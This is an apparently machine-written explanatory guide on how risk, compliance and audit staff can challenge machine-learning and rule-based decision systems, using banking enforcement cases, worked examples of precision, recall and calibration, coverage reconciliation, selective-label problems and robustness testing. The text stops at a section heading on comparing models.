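# The technical skills that risk, compliance and audit staff need to challenge AI systems

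## What control functions do and the basic measures they need

Control functions are the parts of an organisation, such as risk management, compliance and internal audit, that independently check the work of the business. Organisations now use software to make or shape many important decisions, including which payments to stop, which borrowers to refuse and which customers to investigate. Some control staff examine that software. Much of it uses machine learning, which means that it derives its rules from past data instead of following rules that a person wrote. A challenger is a person in a control function who examines such a system and can question its design or use.

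Banks have done this work the longest. US supervisors published guidance on checking models in 2011, and most of the documented cases come from banking. Several of these cases involve fixed rules or conventional statistics, but much of the method still applies to machine learning, because the basic arithmetic for judging a system that flags some people and not others doesn't depend on how the system works.

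### The three lines

Many organisations divide responsibility for risk among "three lines". The first line is the people in the business who own a system, run it and answer for its results. For a model that blocks card payments, these are the head of the card business and the analysts who work through the model's alerts, which are cases it flags for a person to review. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who advise, monitor and challenge the business. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of whether the arrangement works.

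The UK's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had already adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) by Protecht, a risk-software vendor. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, popularised the model in 2013 and revised it in 2020. IIA's *Statements of Position* records a further version, published on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, explains that the latest revision keeps the core structure, in which risk specialists support and challenge management, while internal audit gives assurance and advice without taking management decisions.

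Control functions differ in how independent they are of management. The IIA argued in its 2020 paper that risk and compliance staff are never fully independent, whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. Internal audit is more independent because it answers to the board, has unrestricted access to people and data, and does not give assurance on any activity it is, or recently was, responsible for. An auditor who helped choose a fraud model's settings in the spring therefore cannot give assurance on them that autumn.

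The lines describe roles, and real departments do not always fit them. In many banks, the compliance department runs the anti-money-laundering monitoring system, so the staff who are meant to challenge the system under the three lines model also own it. The 2020 paper allowed for departments, and even individuals, to hold both roles. Norman Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, recalls in GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines* that IIA leaders described the 2013 version to him as a way to explain internal audit's relationships, not a governance framework for organisations to adopt. The organisation chart therefore shows little about who holds which role for an AI system. Somebody has to establish who built the system, who depends on its results, and who can examine it without reviewing their own work.

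Challenging a system is also a different task from building or operating it. A developer chooses the data, method and assumptions, then tests the result. An operator acts on the output. A challenger starts from the finished system and asks whether the evidence supports using it for a particular purpose and group of people. Part of that work is validation, which assesses whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Internal audit has a narrower job. Under the US guidance described below, auditors would generally judge whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it. They still need enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak test.

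### Effective challenge

On 17 April 2026 three US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the older document's central idea of effective challenge, in which objective experts critically evaluate a model's risks and bring about changes, from development through to monitoring in use.

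- Expertise: enough knowledge to make a critical and objective challenge.
- Independence: enough distance from the model to stay objective.
- Standing: enough influence in the organisation to get something changed.

Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing for others to act on their findings. An expert who lacks independence may explain a fault away. An independent reviewer who lacks expertise can confirm that the required documents exist, but not that the test they describe is meaningful. A reviewer who has both but lacks standing writes a correct report, and the organisation keeps using the model unchanged.

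Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that the 2011 guidance tied effective challenge to "incentives, competence, and influence". The new guidance uses similar wording but drops the old text's lengthy treatment of separate reporting lines, pay, and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers. The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure. A challenger's technical skill therefore matters more, because a bank has to use the analysis itself to show that challenge is taking place, where it could once point to a separate validation department.

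In the guidance, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies also warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it. For example, a bank might build a model to rank existing borrowers for a courtesy call and later use it to refuse new applicants. A challenger would object to the new use, even though the code is unchanged and the original test results may all be correct.

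The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and relevant to smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk. The guidance creates no enforceable standards. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), non-compliance alone does not lead to supervisory criticism. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure, since examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law.

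Supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound" practices that stem from poor management of model risk. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule that defines that term, according to an OCC (2026) bulletin. But there is no penalty for ignoring the guidance in SR 26-2, so citing it is now less persuasive in a US bank. Challengers need evidence of what the system misses or whom it wrongly blocks.

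The scope excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to cover, though the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for them in November. The scope also excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that flags every customer who deposits more than a fixed sum of cash in a week could well be one of these. Orrick expects some banks to reconsider whether simple rule-based systems belong in their model inventories, and notes that the agencies withdrew their 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models without replacing it.

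A system's legal label is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. The OCC (2026) says in its examiner framework that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Effective challenge is therefore worth applying to systems outside the guidance's formal scope, including those outside banking and the United States, where other rules on staff competence may apply.

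### What a challenger must be able to answer

Applied to a particular system, effective challenge comes down to four questions.

1. What is left out? Some customers, transactions or kinds of risk may never reach the system, by design or by fault.
2. How does the model behave? A challenger needs to know how the output responds when the inputs change, and whether performance holds up on cases unlike those in the training data.
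3. Why does the threshold sit where it does? A score is the number that a model gives a case, such as an estimated probability of fraud. The decision threshold is the score or value at which the organisation starts to treat the case differently, for example by flagging, refusing or blocking it. Somebody chose that value, and there should be evidence for the choice.
4. What does an output mean? A flag, or a score of 0.8, supports some conclusions about a customer and not others.

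The developers will usually have answers to all four questions. The challenger's task is to reach an answer without relying wholly on theirs, which requires a few measures.

### Measuring a system that flags people

Suppose a bank monitors 100,000 customers a month for signs of money laundering, and 1,000 of them are truly suspicious, meaning that a competent investigator with all the facts would want to report them. Its monitoring system flags 2,000 customers, of whom 500 are truly suspicious. The system therefore misses 500 suspicious customers, wrongly flags 1,500 others, and correctly leaves 97,500 unflagged.

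| | Truly suspicious | Not suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 97,500 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 1% (1,000 of 100,000). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 25% (500 of 2,000). Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags, here 50% (500 of 1,000). The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system flags, here about 1.5% (1,500 of 99,000).

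Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is the figure most likely to appear in a sales presentation. The system is right about the 500 suspicious customers it flags and the 97,500 ordinary ones it leaves alone, so its accuracy is 98%. A system that flagged nobody would miss all 1,000 suspicious customers, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 99%, because it would be right about the other 99,000.

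Accuracy misleads here because ordinary customers outnumber suspicious ones by 99 to 1, so the figure mostly reflects how the system classifies ordinary customers. It also counts every error equally. Missing a money launderer lowers accuracy by the same amount as flagging an innocent customer whose file an analyst closes in ten minutes, though few banks would consider those errors equally serious. Challengers should ask for the four numbers in the middle of the table before accepting an accuracy figure for a rare event.

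A false positive rate of only 1.5% here means that the system flags 1,500 innocent people a month, who account for three out of every four alerts. Many practitioners in financial crime use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that turn out to be false, which here is 75%. Both figures correctly describe the same system, so before comparing two systems on their false positive rates, a challenger has to ask whether the denominator is all innocent customers or all alerts.

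Precision depends on the customers as well as on the system. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The numerator is the share of all customers whom the system correctly flags, and the denominator is the share whom it flags, correctly or not. The bank's figures give 0.005 divided by 0.020, which is 25%. If the system were used in a business where only one customer in 1,000 is suspicious, with the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would fall to about 3%. When a vendor quotes the precision achieved at another bank, the figure therefore partly reflects that bank's customers.

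Precision and recall usually trade off against each other. Lowering the threshold flags more people, so recall rises or stays the same, but precision usually falls because the extra cases look less suspicious. Either figure alone is easy to improve. Flagging all 100,000 customers gives 100% recall, while flagging only the few with the highest scores may bring precision close to 100%.

A real bank could not fill in the whole table. Its analysts review the 2,000 alerts, so it eventually learns that about 500 were correct and can calculate precision. Nobody reviews the other 98,000 customers, so the bank cannot identify the 500 the system missed or calculate recall. A monthly report can therefore show precision rising from 25% to 35%, which looks like an improvement, when someone has only raised the threshold and the system now misses more of the customers it should flag.

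To estimate recall, someone has to check customers the system did not flag, but a random sample may include few or no missed cases. Of the 98,000 unflagged customers, 500 are missed cases, or roughly one in 196. A random sample of 200 would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. A reviewer who finds none in 200 files has therefore learned very little about recall, even though the system misses half of the cases it should catch.

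None of these measures covers customers who never entered the table. If a broken data feed kept the transactions of another 20,000 customers out of the system, precision, recall, the false positive rate and accuracy would all stay the same. Staff therefore need to investigate separately what the table leaves out.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

People who work with these systems use "calibration" to mean two different things. Threshold calibration means choosing a decision threshold and adjusting it based on evidence. Probability calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the customers a model scores at 0.2 should turn out to be suspicious.

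Suppose the bank's system gives each customer a probability of being suspicious and flags everyone at 0.10 or above. If the system is well calibrated, the probabilities for the 2,000 flagged customers should average about 0.25, since a quarter of them are suspicious. The probabilities for the 98,000 others should average about 0.005. An average of 0.60 among the flagged customers would mean the model greatly overstates their risk.

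A system can do well on one kind of calibration and badly on the other. If we halve every score and lower the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the system flags the same 2,000 people. Precision, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but the scores are now wrong as probabilities, and an analyst who reads 0.3 as a 30% chance will underestimate the risk. A model that gives every customer a score of 0.01, the base rate, has calibrated probabilities but is useless, because any threshold flags either everyone or no one. Simple rules, such as a limit on weekly cash deposits, have a threshold but no probabilities, so only threshold calibration applies to them.

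The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies list "recalibration" among the possible responses when a model's performance departs from expectations, but they do not define the word. A finding that asks only for "recalibration" could therefore lead one developer to move the threshold and another to correct the scores. Correcting the scores can also change which customers are flagged without anyone having decided to do so. If the bank's model has been overstating risk and its developers halve the scores but leave the threshold at 0.10, every customer who used to score between 0.10 and 0.20 drops out of the alerts.

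## Finding what the system leaves out

To find the cases that a system never examined, a challenger has to start with everything the organisation is responsible for and trace it through to the people who review alerts. Cases drop out along the way either because somebody decided to exclude them or because of a fault. A fault can go unnoticed for years because the system raises no alert about a record it never received.

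### Drawing and counting the chain

Most monitoring systems follow similar steps. Source systems, such as those that run accounts and cards, record customers and transactions. A data feed copies these records to the monitoring system, often through an intermediate database. Filters and cleaning steps remove records that look irrelevant, duplicated or malformed. The model scores the remaining records, and scores that cross the threshold become alerts. Suppression rules then discard some alerts before anyone reviews them, for example because an analyst cleared the same customer last month. The remaining alerts go to the review queue.

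The system's owners can help draw the chain, but the challenger should get the counts independently, starting with a query on the source systems. At each step, the number of records going in has to equal the number that continue plus the number that leave, and somebody should be able to explain why those records left. The table below uses invented figures for one month at a bank.

| Step | Transactions leaving | Transactions remaining | Explanation on file |
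|---|---|---|---|
| Source systems | – | 10,000,000 | – |
| Bank's own bookkeeping entries | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | No customer involved |
| Payment app with no data feed | 600,000 | 8,400,000 | None |
| Rejections on loading | 300,000 | 8,100,000 | No matching account record |
| Unexplained difference | 50,000 | 8,050,000 | None |
| Duplicates | 50,000 | 8,000,000 | Cleaning rule, never tested |
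| Scores below the threshold | 7,980,000 | 20,000 | Threshold |
| Suppression rules | 8,000 | 12,000 | Recently cleared customers |
| Review queue | – | 12,000 | – |

The model scored only 8 million of the 9 million transactions that involved customers, so coverage is about 89%. The monitoring team could still truthfully report that the model scores every transaction that reaches it. Suppression rules also discard 40% of the alerts, and a report on the review queue would not show this.

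The feed sent 8.4 million records, and the monitoring system logged 8.05 million as loaded and 300,000 as rejected, which leaves 50,000 unexplained. The payment app is harder to find because its 600,000 transactions never entered the feed. Comparing records sent with records received would not reveal them, so the challenger needs a list of products from another source, such as the accounting ledger.

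Metro Bank, a UK retail bank, ran its monitoring system for four and a half years without a regular count of this kind. The *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro from its conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes the consequences. The system rejected any transaction whose account it did not recognise. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, a timestamp error kept the account record out of the feed. The system then rejected every transaction on that account until the record was updated. This and other data faults left more than 60 million transactions (about 6% of the total), worth £51 billion, unmonitored between 2016 and 2020. Staff found the timestamp error in April 2019 while testing an upgrade to the core banking system.

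The rejected records had been collecting in folders that nobody regularly reviewed. Metro also sent the monitoring system internal transactions that did not need monitoring. The system rejected thousands of these a day, and they hid the rejected customer transactions in the same folders. Each justified exclusion therefore needs its own row in the reconciliation, because otherwise it can hide records that should not have been excluded.

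Challengers should also count customers, transactions and money separately, since a fault that looks small in one unit may be large in another. An internal Metro report in 2018 found that 0.48% of customers were outside monitoring. The share of transactions outside monitoring was 10.8% that March, though internal transactions inflated this figure.

In December 2020 Metro introduced a daily check that compares the number of records sent with the number received plus the number rejected. The check is useful, but the totals can agree while customers go unmonitored. Under the timestamp error, the account records would have been missing from both totals, and the rejected transactions would have been counted in both. Someone also has to watch the number of rejections and compare the list of accounts in the source system with the list in the monitoring system. When Metro made that comparison in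 July 2019, it found about 238,000 accounts missing. The timestamp error explained 166,000 of them, and nearly all the others had never had a transaction.

Metro then rescreened the affected customers, but a later audit found that a coding error had left out more than 1,400 of them. Staff therefore also need to reconcile the customers covered by a repair against the full list of those affected.

### Kinds of exclusion

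The payment app in the table is missing because nobody ever connected it to the system. Whole populations can be missing for the same reason, such as the customers of a bank the organisation has just bought.

Data cleaning can leave people out of the data a system is built on. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) builds two example credit scorecards from a public set of 150,000 borrower records. It discards age and number of dependants for ethical reasons, which leaves the scorecards with less information about every borrower. It keeps borrowers with no recorded income by putting them in a separate category. Deleting their records would have excluded a group that may well differ from other borrowers. A cleaning step that deletes extreme values as probable errors may also delete the largest frauds.

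Some risks have no rule or label to cover them. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, so if investigators never recorded a certain type of fraud, the model has no examples of it. A rule may also exist but fail to catch the risk. In August 2020, TD Bank, a large US bank, added payments made through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two existing rules. Those rules flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so the rules covered activity that effectively could not occur, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, part of the bank's 2024 plea agreement. Executives still told the bank's supervisor in 2021 that the bank was monitoring Zelle. A challenger who asks only whether a product is in scope may miss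 this kind of gap.

Suppression rules remove cases after the system has flagged them. HSBC used such rules, and U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its system could produce, which also kept cases from reviewers. Refusals and filters in a language model can have a similar effect. Other cases pass through every stage and get a decision, but nobody learns whether it was right. Refused loans are the standard example, and counting records won't reveal the missing outcomes.

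### A deliberate exclusion and an accidental one

TD Bank chose to leave most of its transactions out of its automated monitoring. According to the Department of Justice, the bank began to limit what it monitored as early as 2008. After about 2011, the system did not cover transfers between TD accounts, most cheques, or any domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that US employers and companies use for wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it did not monitor 14.6 billion transactions (92% of the total number), worth $18.3 trillion (74% of the total value).

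Most of the $18.3 trillion that TD failed to monitor was probably ordinary, since the transactions were a mix of lower and higher risk. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, found that TD had wilfully failed to report suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. That figure is a better guide to the known harm than the $18.3 trillion.

Finding this gap took no special technical skill, because staff already knew about it. In 2012 the bank raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments, largely because it wasn't monitoring them. Staff proposed new rules, but an executive rejected them. Another employee raised the gap in 2019 and again in 2020, without success. In that time the bank never systematically reviewed whether its original decision still made sense. Around 2011 it had also switched off several rules for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to adjust and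 restore them. They stayed off until late 2022, and two money-laundering networks made hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that those rules might have flagged.

At Starling Bank, a UK digital bank, the cause was a configuration fault. Banks compare their customers' names with official lists of people under financial sanctions, whose money they must not handle. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling, the bank's system had since 20 July 2017 compared individual customers only with listed people who were UK citizens or residents. Only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list met that condition.

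In January 2023 Starling's second line began a full review of sanctions screening. On 30 January it discovered that the system had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022, and traced this to the fault. Starling corrected the configuration and rescreened about 3.5 million customers in two weeks, which produced roughly 48,000 possible matches for staff to review. The bank confirmed that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

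The omission was less clearly accidental than the word "fault" suggests. In March 2021, almost two years before the second line discovered it, the FCA had told Starling that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned individuals known to live in or have links to the UK. Starling accepted the risk of opening an account for someone whose move to Britain the authorities had missed, but gave little reason for doing so. An exclusion can therefore start as an error and become a decision once someone learns of it and leaves it in place.

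Knowing whether an exclusion was deliberate or accidental helps a challenger decide where to look. Requirements, meeting minutes or rejected proposals usually document a deliberate exclusion, and the challenger can check whether the stated reason holds. An accidental exclusion may not be documented at all, so the challenger has to test the system to find it.

TD's system monitored transactions and Starling's screened names, and neither case concerns a model that learned from data. The same methods for finding gaps apply to learned models, which also depend on a data feed. But repairing the feed may not be enough, because if the missing records were also absent from the training data, the model may still score them badly.

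### Testing for gaps

Reconciliation shows whether records arrive, but the counts can balance even when the system doesn't examine those records properly. Coinbase Europe, the Irish arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had 21 monitoring rules. Five of them compared the addresses in a transaction with lists of high-risk addresses, but configuration errors caused them to miss some matches. The other rules worked as designed. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), between April 2021 and April 2022 the system did not fully monitor 30.4 million transactions, 31% of the company's total. Banking Dive reports that the code overlooked addresses containing special characters such as "&".

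Testers can find this kind of fault by planting known cases. They create records that should certainly trigger an alert, enter them at the start of the chain and check whether the alerts reach the queue. For a sanctions system, these could be fictitious customers with names from the sanctions list. At Starling one test might have been enough, because there was a 98.7% chance that the system ignored a name drawn at random from the list. A tester who chose familiar British names could have missed the fault, so the draw has to be random.

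Rarer faults need more cases. If a fault affects a share *q* of cases, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen test cases reveals it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A tester needs 299 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of cases. Adding awkward cases on purpose is more efficient, such as records with special characters, accented names or blank postcodes, and accounts that a customer opens and uses on the same day. The tester should enter them in the source system or a faithful copy, because feeding them straight to the model skips the steps where Metro's records disappeared. Someone must also remove them afterwards so that they do not lead to false reports to the authorities or end up in the next round of training data.

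A rule that stops producing alerts is also worth investigating. Suppose a rule has averaged three alerts a week. If alerts arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of a week without any is e⁻³, or about 5%, so one such week means little. The chance of four in a row is about six in a million. Alerts have to be counted separately for each rule, because a normal total can hide a rule that has stopped working. Starling kept no operational figures on the volume or trend of its sanctions alerts, so nobody had a normal level that would have made seven months without an alert stand out. A rule that has never produced an alert has no normal level to compare with, so only a planted case will show whether it works.

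Known exclusions belong in a register, and for each one the challenger should ask for its size, its reason, its next review date and the name of a person in the business who accepts the risk. After a year or two, TD's cash rules would have been hard to justify in such a register, because the stated reason was a recalibration that nobody was carrying out. A register cannot force an executive to act, but it makes it harder for a temporary measure to stay in place for years, as TD's did for eleven.

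### When an exclusion is justified

Some exclusions are sensible. Metro did not need to monitor its internal transactions as it did its customers' transactions. Law or ethics may rule out using a data field. A bank may decide that a product carries so little risk that monitoring it would cost more than it is worth, or that another control already covers it.

If the bank left transactions out because it considers them low risk, it should have checked a sample. Suppose reviewers examine 300 of the 600,000 payment app transactions in the invented example and find nothing suspicious. By the usual 95% standard, as many as about 1% of the transactions, or 6,000, could still be suspicious. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those transactions could be. The answer may also change as the product grows, so even a well-supported exclusion needs a review date. If the bank left the transactions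 out because another control covers the risk, the challenger should plant a test case in that control as well.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan. Its repayment records therefore cover only the people it accepted, and a model trained on them learns little about the people the lender refused. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have failed to appear in court.

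Some missing outcomes can be recovered. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only if the person is accepted. An investigator can review an unflagged bank customer's file to find out whether the customer is laundering money, but a refused loan applicant has no repayment record to review.

Repayment outcomes can be missing for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public data from LendingClub, a US online lender, covering 390,644 applications from 2012. The lender issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, a rate of about 16%. It rejected the other 337,277 applications. If LendingClub had funded all of them, the overall default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant had repaid, to 89%, if none had. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the rejected applicants.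 The files also record some details differently for the two groups. For example, the lender may have reduced the amount shown for an issued loan, while a rejected application shows the full amount requested.

Tests on past borrowers leave out the applicants who were rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that such tests overstate how well a new model will perform on everyone who applies, because accepted applicants are the ones an earlier model rated least risky. Fairness tests that need repayment outcomes also leave out rejected applicants, but a challenger can still compare acceptance rates between groups, because the lender knows whom it accepted.

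Retraining a model on the outcomes of the applicants it accepted can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which the model accepts only one kind of applicant, and every accepted applicant turns out well. Retraining on those results pushes the model's single parameter to its limit, because the data contain no evidence against the rule. If the rule is wrong about the people it rejects, retraining this way will never reveal the error.

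Lenders often respond with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding those estimates to the training data. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label each refused applicant as a likely good or bad borrower, and trains again on both groups. This usually assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics *x*, the accepted and the refused are equally likely to default:

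$$P(\text{default}\mid x,\ \text{accepted}) = P(\text{default}\mid x,\ \text{refused})$$

Statisticians call such data "missing at random", although the refusals are not random in the everyday sense. The assumption can hold if the lender always followed a score based on the recorded data, but it fails if staff used information missing from that data. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff rejecting applicants because of a court judgment when the model would have accepted them.

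Suppose that 500 applicants have similar scores. The lender accepts 400, of whom 20 default, and refuses 100 because of court judgments that are not in the model's data. Reject inference would apply the 5% default rate to the refused group and predict five defaults. If 30 of the refused applicants would really have defaulted, the true rate for all 500 is 10%, twice the model's estimate. A lender can instead assume that refused applicants are riskier by some chosen amount, but then the result depends on that choice. If the lender has always refused everyone below a certain score, the model also has no repayment data for that range and has to extrapolate.

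A more sophisticated correction relies on a "shadow variable", a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but played no direct part in the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Such variables are generally hard to find because a lender trying to predict default will use any characteristic that helps, so the characteristics that predict repayment tend to have influenced its decision.

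The most direct check is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse and see whether they repay. This costs money because some will default, and few researchers have had such data. Kozodoi and colleagues had it from a consumer lender. They concluded that reject inference is difficult and has only "modest potential" to improve a model, and they found more value in correcting the model's evaluation. Using their adjusted estimates to decide how many applicants to accept improved profit by about 8%.

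A challenger who reviews a credit model should ask what share of the training labels are estimates, what the lender assumed about the people it refused, and whether it ever approved a sample of applicants at random. If there is no such sample, the developers can at least recalculate the results assuming that refused applicants default at, say, twice the estimated rate. The lender should use the model more cautiously if it looks good only under the original assumption.

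Random approval is not always possible. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), nobody could observe whether some patients would have recovered, because of decisions about their treatment. The study uses standard measures where the outcome is certain and asks medical experts to judge what would have happened to the other patients. Those judgments are imperfect, so results that rely on them should be reported separately to let a challenger see how much of the model's apparent performance depends on them.

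## Testing how the model behaves when conditions change

Counting records shows which cases reach the model. A challenger then has to find out how the model treats them, including cases unlike those in the training data. Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data they built it from, so a good result shows only that the model works on similar cases, not that it will keep working as customers, fraudsters and the economy change.

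Many studies of such changes report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many cases a system will flag or miss. The AUC is also unstable when positive cases are rare. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, applied one simulated classifier to ten test sets of 1,000 cases each. The AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 when 30% of cases were positive, and from 0.77 to 0.89 when 1% were.

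### Later periods and separate groups

A challenger should start by testing the model on data from a later period than the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026), which compares 11 models on 142 datasets, gives the example of two analysts who use the same transactions. One wants to find past fraud for investigators to follow up, so a random test sample is fair. The other wants to stop new fraud as it happens and has to test on later transactions, because a random sample would give the model information about the test period that it won't have in use.

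Camacho recommends leaving a gap between the training data and the test data as long as the model will run without an update. If a bank updates its model once a year, testing it on the month after the training data ends is too easy.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measured the effect on 1.35 million loans. They trained a credit model on loans issued from mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and left it unchanged. Its AUC averaged 0.608 on loans issued from 2010 to 2018, against 0.661 for a model retrained every year on the previous three years of loans. Age may not explain the whole gap, since the unchanged model was trained only on loans issued during a financial crisis. The retrained model also used information that no lender would have. For 2015, it was trained on the outcomes of loans issued as late as December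 2014, many of which would still have been running.

Results by subgroup come next. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study applied one alert threshold to 31,951 hospital stays near Boston.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
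|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35.2% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 58.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67.1% | 32.2% | 13.7% |
| All | 1,049 | 62.0% | 12.4% | 14.5% |

The model missed almost two thirds of the younger patients with sepsis and flagged almost a third of the older patients who didn't have it. The bottom row doesn't show either problem. Recall for younger patients is uncertain because there were only 54 cases, but the usual 95% range, about 24% to 49%, is still well below the figure for patients over 69. Whether recall should be equal across groups is a separate question, because some measures of fairness conflict.

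An overall AUC can also be higher than the AUC for the group that contains most of the positive cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version of the same model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The overall AUC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of sepsis cases. The overall AUC is probably higher because it includes the 68% of visitors whom the emergency department sent home, who are easier to distinguish from seriously ill patients.

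Grouped records, such as those from the same customer or hospital, can also distort a test if a group appears in both the training and the test data. *Beyond IID* shows on two example datasets that ignoring such groups drastically changed the ranking of the models. A bank that plans to use a model in a new country should therefore test it on data from a country that the developers kept out of training.

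### Changing the inputs

Changing one input at a time shows how strongly the model responds to each one. For example, a challenger can take 1,000 past loan applications, raise the stated income by 1%, leave everything else the same and score them again. If many decisions change, the model is relying on differences too small to mean much. The test describes the model and doesn't predict what would happen to a person whose income really rose. Some changes create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Attribution tools, which divide a score among its inputs, can help the challenger choose which inputs to test first.

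The challenger next enters extreme and missing values, such as an income of zero, an income of a billion, a negative age and a blank postcode, and checks whether the system rejects the record, substitutes a value or produces an ordinary-looking score. The type of model affects what to expect. Most models built from decision trees give an income of a billion the same score as the highest income in their training data. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, extrapolates beyond that range.

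Values substituted for missing data can hide a risk. In the system that Dutta and colleagues tested, a missing entry for oxygen supply counted as "room air", meaning the patient was not receiving extra oxygen. That is reasonable if nurses record oxygen only when they give it. But if a data feed loses those entries, patients on oxygen will look healthier than they are. A challenger can delete the entries for patients known to be on oxygen and see how far their scores fall.

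For some inputs, the direction of the effect is clear in advance. More missed payments should not lower a borrower's estimated risk. If *f* is the estimated risk, *m* the number of missed payments and *x* everything else about the borrower, then

$$f(x,\,m+1)\ \ge\ f(x,\,m)$$

should hold for every borrower. Raising *m* from 0 to 6 for 1,000 borrowers gives 6,000 comparisons, and the challenger records how often the risk falls and by how much. It can fall because of the selective labels described earlier. If a lender accepted people with four missed payments only when staff knew of a good reason, those people may have repaid unusually well, and the model will treat a fourth missed payment as reassuring. Developers can often prevent this by constraining the model during training. The challenger should write down the expected directions before seeing any results, since it is easy to invent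 a justification afterwards.

Stressed conditions change many inputs at once. To imitate a recession, a challenger might cut incomes by 10%, raise card balances and add missed payments, then count how many more customers cross the threshold. This shows whether the scores respond sensibly and whether staff could handle the alerts, but not whether the scores would still be accurate, because in a real recession people with the same recorded characteristics may default more often.

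Covid-19 changed conditions more abruptly than most invented scenarios do. *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model* describes a model for predicting which emergency patients with suspected Covid would die or need organ support. The share of patients with those outcomes ranged from about 36% in an early wave to 2% in the Omicron wave, and the model performed worse on the test groups than in development. Precision depends on the base rate, so a fall from 36% to 2% would by itself cut precision from 82% to 14% for a model with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

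### Comparing with other models

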